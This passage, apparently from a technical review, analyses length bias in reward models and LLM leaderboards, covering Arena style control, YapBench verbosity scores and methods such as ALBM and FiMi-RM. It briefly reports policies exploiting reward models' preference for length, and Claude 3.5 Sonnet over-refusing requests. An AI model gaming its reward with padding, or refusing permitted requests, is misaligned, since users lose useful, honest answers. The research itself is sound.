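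The experimental version of Maverick dropped from second place to fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Later that month the Arena, by then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to the regression. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the experimental Maverick again loses places when the regression controls for style and sentiment. Very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029 and negative ones −0.043. The coefficient for length was 0.238, more than five times the size of any other and close to its value eight months earlier.

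Length and formatting thus gave the experimental version some of its advantage, though perhaps not most of it. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put the downloadable version in 32nd place. If that is right, the two versions were about thirty places apart, and style control removed only three places of that gap. The rest of the gap could come from qualities that voters had good reason to value, or from aspects of style that a few simple counts don't capture. The episode is also weak evidence about reward models in particular, because a developer can optimise for human preference with a reward model, with DPO or by choosing different example responses, and the Arena's phrase covers all three.

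### When fuller answers deserve to win

Both corrections estimate the effect of length from answers whose lengths were not randomly varied. The length coefficient therefore includes the value of the extra useful content in longer answers, as it does in Stiennon and colleagues' regression on summaries. The correction removes that value from the score too.

Suppose voters care only about how many useful points an answer covers, and every extra 100 tokens add enough points to raise the log-odds of winning by 0.3. Model A writes 100 tokens more than model B on average and wins 57% of their comparisons. A regression that includes length but no measure of coverage attributes the whole 0.3 to length. It then gives the two models equal strength and a corrected win rate of 50%, although no voter rewarded length. If A had written 100 fewer tokens, it would have covered fewer points. The corrected figure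 describes a version of A that writes less without covering less, which may not be possible.

Interconnects noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests in its Arena battles with GPT-4o-mini. A refusal is usually short, and a user who wanted help has good reason to vote against it. The regression can attribute part of such a loss to length and raise the refusing model's score accordingly. LMSYS mentions that a later version could include words associated with refusal as a feature.

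LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question explains its steps. The group hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Dubois and colleagues say they assume that users of the benchmark want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. They fit the length coefficient φ separately for each model, so a model that wins mainly when it writes a thorough answer gets a large coefficient. If that model also writes more than the baseline on average, the correction lowers its score more than that of a model whose extra words had no effect.

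This affects how to read the length-controlled win rates for calibration, SimPO, SamPO and RRM, which all come from this procedure. The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters. In all four of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the policy trained on calibrated scores wrote shorter answers than that, and the policy trained on the original scores wrote longer ones. If the length coefficient includes some useful content, the correction gives the first policy credit for content it left out and denies the second credit for content it included. This could explain part of the seven to ten points gained by calibration, but how much is unknown because nobody has measured how much of the coefficient reflects content.

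### How long current assistants' answers are

Win rates, corrected or not, don't show whether an answer was longer than it needed to be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure this directly for requests where a short answer is clearly enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts in three categories:

- Sixty contain little or no usable information, such as "help", a row of emojis or the number 42. A brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement is enough.
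- Another 126 are factual questions with a single short answer, such as who wrote *1984*.
- The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or one command, such as the command that counts the lines in a file.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. The excess length, or YapScore, is

max(0, length of the response − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

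in characters, without formatting marks. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median excess in the three categories. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the sufficient answer is "0". A response of 147 characters that adds the Fahrenheit value and a remark about impurities has an excess of 146.

The researchers tested 76 models without a system prompt and counted only the final answer, not any separate reasoning. The table gives the excess in characters for some of the models.

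| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

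GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index. Small differences near the top of the table mean little because the baseline is strict. A model that names the largest planet in a complete sentence, instead of answering "Jupiter", has an excess of 43 characters. The larger figures, however, represent text that few users would want. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 also described Fleming's vacation, the wartime production of the drug and the Nobel Prize, then summarised it all.

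Among the 57 models with known release dates, the index rose slightly with date (r = 0.21), which the researchers read as a mild upward trend. But release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this small among 57 models could easily arise by chance. Successive models from one developer can differ by far more than this trend. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had the highest index of all 76 models, and its later GLM-4.7 had the fourth lowest. Switching on a model's reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It halved DeepSeek V3.2's index and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

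These models date from 2025 or earlier, and by September 2026 Arena was listing successors such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. YapBench also leaves out requests that call for detail, so a low index doesn't show that a model can judge when a longer answer is appropriate. Consumer products usually add a system prompt, which can change answer length considerably.

These figures don't establish that reward models cause the excess. Borisov and colleagues say the padding on factual questions is consistent with preference training and AI judges that reward thorough-looking answers. It is just as consistent with wordy example responses in supervised training, a training objective that adds length, or a developer's choice of a chattier style. YapBench compares finished assistants, which may differ in all of these respects. To measure the reward model's contribution, a developer would have to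 run the prompts on one model before and after preference training, then repeat the training with only the reward model changed.

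## Corrections that let the right length depend on the question, 2025 to 2026

Corrections such as ODIN and post-hoc calibration remove whatever link between score and length they find across the whole dataset. They don't distinguish between questions that need a short answer, such as the freezing point of water, and questions that need several paragraphs, such as how vaccines work. A corrected reward model may therefore undervalue long answers where a question needs them.

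Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that length legitimately influences human preferences, but to a degree that varies with the query. They contrast requests to explain something "like I'm five", where they expect people to prefer detail, with a specific question about what makes garlic taste spicy. In their view, earlier corrections lost accuracy because they suppressed the influence of length equally for both kinds of query.

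In an invented example, half the prompts ask for a fact and half for an explanation. Every 100 extra tokens add 0.6 points' worth of useful content to an explanation but none to a factual answer. The table shows how much two reward models raise the score per 100 extra tokens, before and after a correction that brings the average rise to zero.

| | Factual question | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Justified rise in score | 0 | 0.6 |
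| Reward model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward model A, corrected | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reward model B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward model B, corrected | 0 | 0 |

Reward model A has learned which questions need longer answers, but it adds an unjustified 0.2 to the slope for both factual answers and explanations. Subtracting 0.2 from both slopes would fix it, so the correction fails only because it subtracts more than that. Reward model B has learned only the average slope. Subtracting the same amount everywhere still leaves factual answers and explanations with the same slope, so only a correction that depends on the prompt can help.

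### A length weight that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues call their method adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). It starts from ODIN's two scores, q for quality and ℓ for length, but keeps the length score after training. It also adds a third output, w, computed from the prompt alone, which sets how much length should count:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y)

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.4 and a length score of 0.2, and a long answer to the same prompt has scores of 1.0 and 1.2. If the total is the quality score plus w times the length score, the short answer scores higher when w is 0.1 (1.42 to 1.12), and the long answer scores higher when w is 0.8 (1.96 to 1.56).

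The training loss has four parts. The main one is the usual ranking loss on the combined score. The second applies the same loss to the quality score and the length score separately, so each has to help predict the label on its own. The other two are ODIN's length loss and its penalty on overlap between the two sets of output weights. The method needs no labels beyond ordinary preference pairs, and scoring a response takes the reward model 0.75% longer.

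The researchers trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on the WebGPT comparisons. They called a test pair "length-sensitive" if annotators preferred the longer response and "length-neutral" if annotators preferred the shorter one. The table gives accuracy on each group and the rank correlation between score and length.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Correlation |
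|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 |

The ordinary model's figures imply that annotators preferred the longer response in about 59% of these pairs. Based on that estimate, ALBM came closest to the annotators' overall rate, picking the longer response 60% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary model and 48% for the two earlier corrections.

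The drop from 74% to 60% doesn't show that the correction adapts to the question, because a single well-chosen weight on length, the same for every prompt, might also produce it. The paper has no such run for comparison. Dividing the pairs by which response won doesn't settle this, because that split reflects the two particular responses, not the kind of question. For example, an open-ended question counts as length-neutral whenever its longer answer is the worse one.

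A test on questions from four Reddit forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, gives better evidence that the method adapts. For each forum, the researchers lengthened the preferred responses and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed between the two versions. ODIN's accuracy changed little, while the ordinary reward model's changed a lot in every forum. ALBM's dependence on length varied between forums, and it followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than the other two models did. However, four forums are a small sample, and a forum is only a rough guide to how long an answer a particular question needs.

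ALBM beat both earlier corrections in accuracy in every further test, but it did not always match the ordinary reward model:

| Test | Ordinary | ALBM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 59.1% |
| WebGPT, Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 62.9% |

The researchers also ran PPO against each reward model. The supervised model's responses averaged 198 tokens. Training with the ordinary reward model raised the average to 261, while ALBM raised it about half as much, to 228. ODIN raised it to 206. The reward model trained on length-balanced data lowered it to 125, the kind of overcorrection that Bu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

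GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the ordinary policy. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. The difference between the two came entirely from prompts where annotators had preferred the longer response. On the other prompts, both policies were eight points ahead of the ordinary one. There were probably few comparisons, since every rate within the two groups of prompts is a multiple of 2%, which is what 50 prompts per group would produce. If there were 100 prompts in all, the nine-point lead of ALBM's policy would have a standard error of about eight points and could easily be chance.

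The method learns the weight w from the same labels as everything else, so if annotators liked padding in answers to open-ended questions, the reward model will learn to reward padding there. Training also makes the length score follow length as closely as possible, so a positive weight favours ever longer answers. Although the method can learn that length matters for a question, it cannot represent that 200 tokens would be enough.

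### The shape of the score–length curve

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* addresses a different simplification, which is that ODIN penalises only the linear (Pearson) correlation between the quality score and length. If scores rose up to 100 tokens and fell symmetrically after that, this correlation could be zero even though length strongly affected the score. The paper's method, FiMi-RM, first learns the curve relating score to length and then removes its effect.

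Training has three stages. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then freeze it and train a tiny second network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict its scores from length alone. This network adjusts its predictions r̂ to maximise

|ρ(r, r̂)|

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between actual and predicted scores. The predictions can follow any curve, so a high correlation here doesn't require a straight-line relation with length. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the usual ranking loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, which it now has to minimise. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the small one can pick up whatever dependence on length remains.

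The May 2025 version of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes three phases in the fitted curve. The score rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, rose more slowly and unevenly from 100 to 200, and showed no clear pattern after that. The final version, published in 2026, reports only two phases, a near-linear rise up to 100 tokens and then a flatter stretch that sometimes slopes slightly downwards.

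Both curves come from reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogues, in which responses average fewer than 80 tokens, according to Park and colleagues. The erratic part may therefore reflect a shortage of long responses. The curves also combine different prompts, so part of the early rise could be justified, for example if very short replies often fail to answer the question.

The final experiments used 30,000 preference pairs and two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the test data, annotators preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs. With Qwen, the ordinary reward model was 80.7% accurate on those pairs and 56.9% accurate on the rest, while FiMi-RM was 73.6% and 65.7% accurate. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8% with FiMi-RM. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose the longer response in about 65% of pairs and FiMi-RM in about 57%, which is close to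 the annotators' 58%.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-8 sampling, to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO, and as the reward in GRPO. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate against the supervised model and the average response length in characters.

| Use | Ordinary | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, Qwen | 68.3% (638) | 69.2% (620) | 71.4% (512) | 72.6% (543) |
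| Best-of-8, Gemma | 62.9% (756) | 62.7% (712) | 63.5% (684) | 66.7% (534) |
| DPO, Qwen | 58.6% (1,089) | 57.7% (980) | 58.9% (1,044) | 62.2% (757) |
| DPO, Gemma | 57.4% (1,135) | 57.8% (1,077) | 58.0% (905) | 59.5% (773) |
| GRPO, Qwen | 58.8% (1,285) | – | – | 67.4% (999) |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in every row, with or without the length adjustment. The largest gain came with GRPO, where the policy could exploit the reward throughout training. On RLHFlow, a more varied set of preferences from eight sources, best-of-8 with FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 62.0% to 66.6% but shortened responses by only 2%, so a better score doesn't always require much shorter answers.

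It is less clear how much the curve itself contributes. When the researchers replaced the small network with a straight line and repeated best-of-8 sampling with Qwen, the win rate was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full method. With a straight line, the penalty reduces to the correlation between score and length, which ODIN already penalises. The 0.9-point gap is smaller than an inconsistency in the paper, which gives the ordinary reward model's win rate as 68.25% in one place and 69.25% in another. A polynomial curve had a win rate of 67.1%, worse than no correction.

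The researchers did not compare FiMi-RM with post-hoc calibration, which would have been informative because calibration can also fit a curve and needs no retraining. FiMi-RM shares a limitation with calibration, because its small network receives the length of the response but not the prompt, and so the method applies the same curve to questions about capital cities and questions about vaccines. In the example with reward models A and B, it would not restore the credit that explanations lose.

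### Pairs that vary either length or content

Another way to separate length from content is to change the training pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use a language model to write counterfactual versions of a response, which change either its length or its content and keep the other the same.

In an invented example of the construction, a user asks why onions make people cry. A dataset contains two responses, and the annotator preferred the longer one.

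| Response | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | Cutting an onion breaks its cells, which lets an enzyme react with sulphur compounds. The reaction produces a gas that drifts up to your eyes and irritates them. Your eyes then make tears to wash it out. Chilling the onion for half an hour first slows the reaction. | 48 |
| B | Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates your eyes. | 10 |
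| A′, a short rewrite of A | Cutting onions triggers a reaction that makes an eye-irritating gas; chilling them slows it. | 14 |
| A″, A with its content changed | The same four sentences, but with a dye in place of the gas and advice to warm the onion. | 48 |

Kim and colleagues look for cases where an existing reward model scores response A above B, but scores B above A′, a shorter rewrite that is supposed to say the same as A. They take this reversal as a sign that A had scored higher because of its length. They generate many such rewrites for each pair and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. Each biased pair yields two kinds of training example, and length can't predict the label in either. One labels B as better than A′, where both are short, and the other labels A as better than A″, where both are long.

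The researchers began with RLHFlow and kept pairs whose preferred response was clearly longer, sorting lengths into five bins. They sampled 50,000 of these pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewrites, split almost evenly between the two kinds. Their test flagged 47% of the original pairs as length-biased, which yielded 412,286 training examples. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on these examples, one starting from the base model OpenLLaMA and another from an existing reward model for Anthropic's dialogues.

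This method depends on the rewrites changing only a response's length. A′ in the example no longer mentions the enzyme, the sulphur compounds or the tears. B could therefore beat A′ because of the lost content or the clumsier sentence, even if the original preference for A was sound. Some of the real rewrites had to cut much more. The researchers kept pairs up to three bins apart, so a response of 400 tokens might have had to shrink to fewer than 98. Lengthening can also make a response worse. A sample rewrite of a reply about a musician's albums adds phrases such as "it is indeed true that", which a good reward model should mark down.

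The rewrites that change content can have the opposite problem. Training always treats the original as better than the changed version, but one of the rewriting instructions asks GPT-4o-mini to elaborate with relevant examples, which can improve a reply. For the reply about albums, the rewrite named two of the musician's hit singles and was arguably more informative than the original. Other changes made the reply worse, as the researchers intended, such as a version that wrongly calls the singer's fourth album his fifth.

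The researchers filtered the rewrites with a classifier that judges whether two responses have the same content. But they trained it on the same rewrites and labelled every attempt to preserve content as a success, so it could hardly learn to identify the failures, and it passed about 99% of the rewrites. The data also contain a new shortcut. In every pair of the second kind, the preferred response is the original and the rejected one is GPT-4o-mini's, so a reward model could get the labels right by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style.

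The table shows the reward models' scores on two versions of RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred a much shorter answer. Random guessing would score 50% on the first test, 25% on the second and 50% on the third.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| ODIN, retrained | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
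| Counterfactual pairs, from base model | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| Counterfactual pairs, from ordinary reward model | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

The ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in three-quarters of the Arena pairs. Training on counterfactual pairs removed that tendency, but the resulting 50% is what random guessing would produce, and the scores on the other benchmarks are also close to chance. The counterfactual reward models had stopped relying on length but had not learned to identify the better answer.

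After PPO, their two policies nevertheless had length-controlled win rates of 36% and 37% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Their unadjusted win rates were also higher, at 31% and 33% compared with 28%. ODIN's policy had a win rate of only 12%, but it was trained with different software and settings, so the comparison between methods is weak.

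PPO with the counterfactual reward models roughly halved the average response length, to about 1,100. This is puzzling because PPO with the ordinary reward model had not lengthened responses, which averaged 2,048, compared with 2,061 for the supervised model. Shorter answers may have suited a small model whose long answers contained a lot of filler. But a reward model unaffected by length, as Kim and colleagues intended, would shorten answers only if shorter answers tended to have better content, and the near-chance rankings give little reason to think that these reward models could distinguish better content from worse.

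### One response under two prompts

A rewrite changes a response while the prompt stays the same. In 2025, Cai, Zhu and colleagues proposed the reverse in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. Several of them also worked on FiMi-RM. They keep the response fixed and compare it under two prompts, one whose length request it meets and one whose request it breaks. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form with the roles of prompt and response exchanged:

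−log σ(r(x⁺, y) − r(x⁻, y))

Here x⁺ is the prompt whose length request the response y satisfies, and x⁻ is the one whose request it doesn't.

Adding "Answer in at least 40 words" or "Answer in at most 20 words" to the onion question gives both kinds of prompt. Response A, with 48 words, should score higher under the first instruction, and Response B, with 10, should score higher under the second. A program can count the words, so nobody has to judge these comparisons. A language model doesn't have to rewrite the responses either, so there is no risk of losing the details about the enzyme or the tears.

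Using short and long responses together also keeps the reward model from learning a shortcut. If the data contained only long responses, the model could learn to score any prompt containing "at least" higher, without looking at the response. B reverses the order, so the model has to compare the requested length with the actual length.

What this loss leaves untouched follows from the algebra. Suppose the score is the sum of the answer's quality, a bonus of a per token, and a bonus m for meeting the request. Quality and length are the same under both prompts, so the difference in score is

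m(x⁺, y) − m(x⁻, y)

The constant a has dropped out, so training on these comparisons rewards a model for following length requests but does not directly reduce a general preference for longer responses. Any reduction in that preference has to be indirect. For instance, the reward model might learn to treat length as something the prompt specifies, which would change what it learns from the ordinary preference pairs.

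The approach suits cases that calibration handles badly, such as prompts that ask for brevity. But most users don't state a word count, so the reward model must infer the length they want, such as one word for the capital of Australia or several paragraphs for a question about vaccines. Counting the words in a response can't provide a label for that preference.

### A penalty for scores that change with length

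*Beyond Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, turns the strict causal definition of length bias into a training goal. The researchers add a regularisation term to the loss instead of rewriting responses to different lengths. The term discourages the reward model's learned representation of a response from varying with length.

This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Short and long responses can have the same average score while the long ones' scores vary much more, and best-of-N sampling would then still select mostly long ones. If both groups average 1.0, with standard deviations of 0.1 for short responses and 0.5 for long ones, about 27% of long responses score above 1.3, compared with about 0.1% of short ones. Matching the whole distribution across lengths also removes this difference.

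However, the causal definition implies equal distributions for short and long responses only if the two groups contain equally good content. Calibration makes much the same independence assumption. If the longer responses are better, the penalty will push the reward model to discard features that identify good content.

### Assumptions, labels and tests on policies

Only two of the five methods let the right length depend on the prompt. The others try to remove length more precisely.

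| Method | Main assumption | Additional data | Uses the prompt to decide the role of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBM | The prompt determines how much length should count | None | Yes |
| FiMi-RM | Any regular relation between length and score is bias | None | No |
| Counterfactual pairs | A language model can change length and content separately | Rewritten responses, labelled automatically | No |
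| Response-conditioned comparisons | A stated request can represent the length a user wants | Prompts with length requests, checked by counting | Yes, for stated requests |
| Causal regularisation | Content is equally good at every length | None | No |

All five corrections still need ordinary human or AI preferences at some point. Counterfactual training depends on them least directly, since the flip test and the type of rewrite determine the labels on its final examples. In the onion example, the test overrides the annotator's choice of A because of how a reward model rated A′. This could be an advantage if annotators tend to reward padding. ALBM, by contrast, can only reproduce the preferences it learns from.

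The studies of ALBM, FiMi-RM and counterfactual pairs all trained policies as well as running ranking tests. This matters because two reward models with identical rankings can still produce different policies. FiMi-RM has the broadest evidence, with two base models and several ways of using the reward. ALBM's evidence comes from one policy experiment that was probably small. The policies trained on counterfactual pairs improved the most, but that experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and a reward model that could barely rank responses.

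None of these policy experiments measured whether answers had the right length for each question. The researchers report average lengths over all prompts, and an average of 228 tokens could come from a mix of short factual answers and long explanations, or from answers that are all about 228 tokens long. A direct test would need people to sort prompts by how much detail each one requires, before seeing any responses. Researchers could then report length and quality for each group. YapBench's questions would work as the prompts that need short answers, but the test would also need prompts where a brief answer leaves out something the user wanted.
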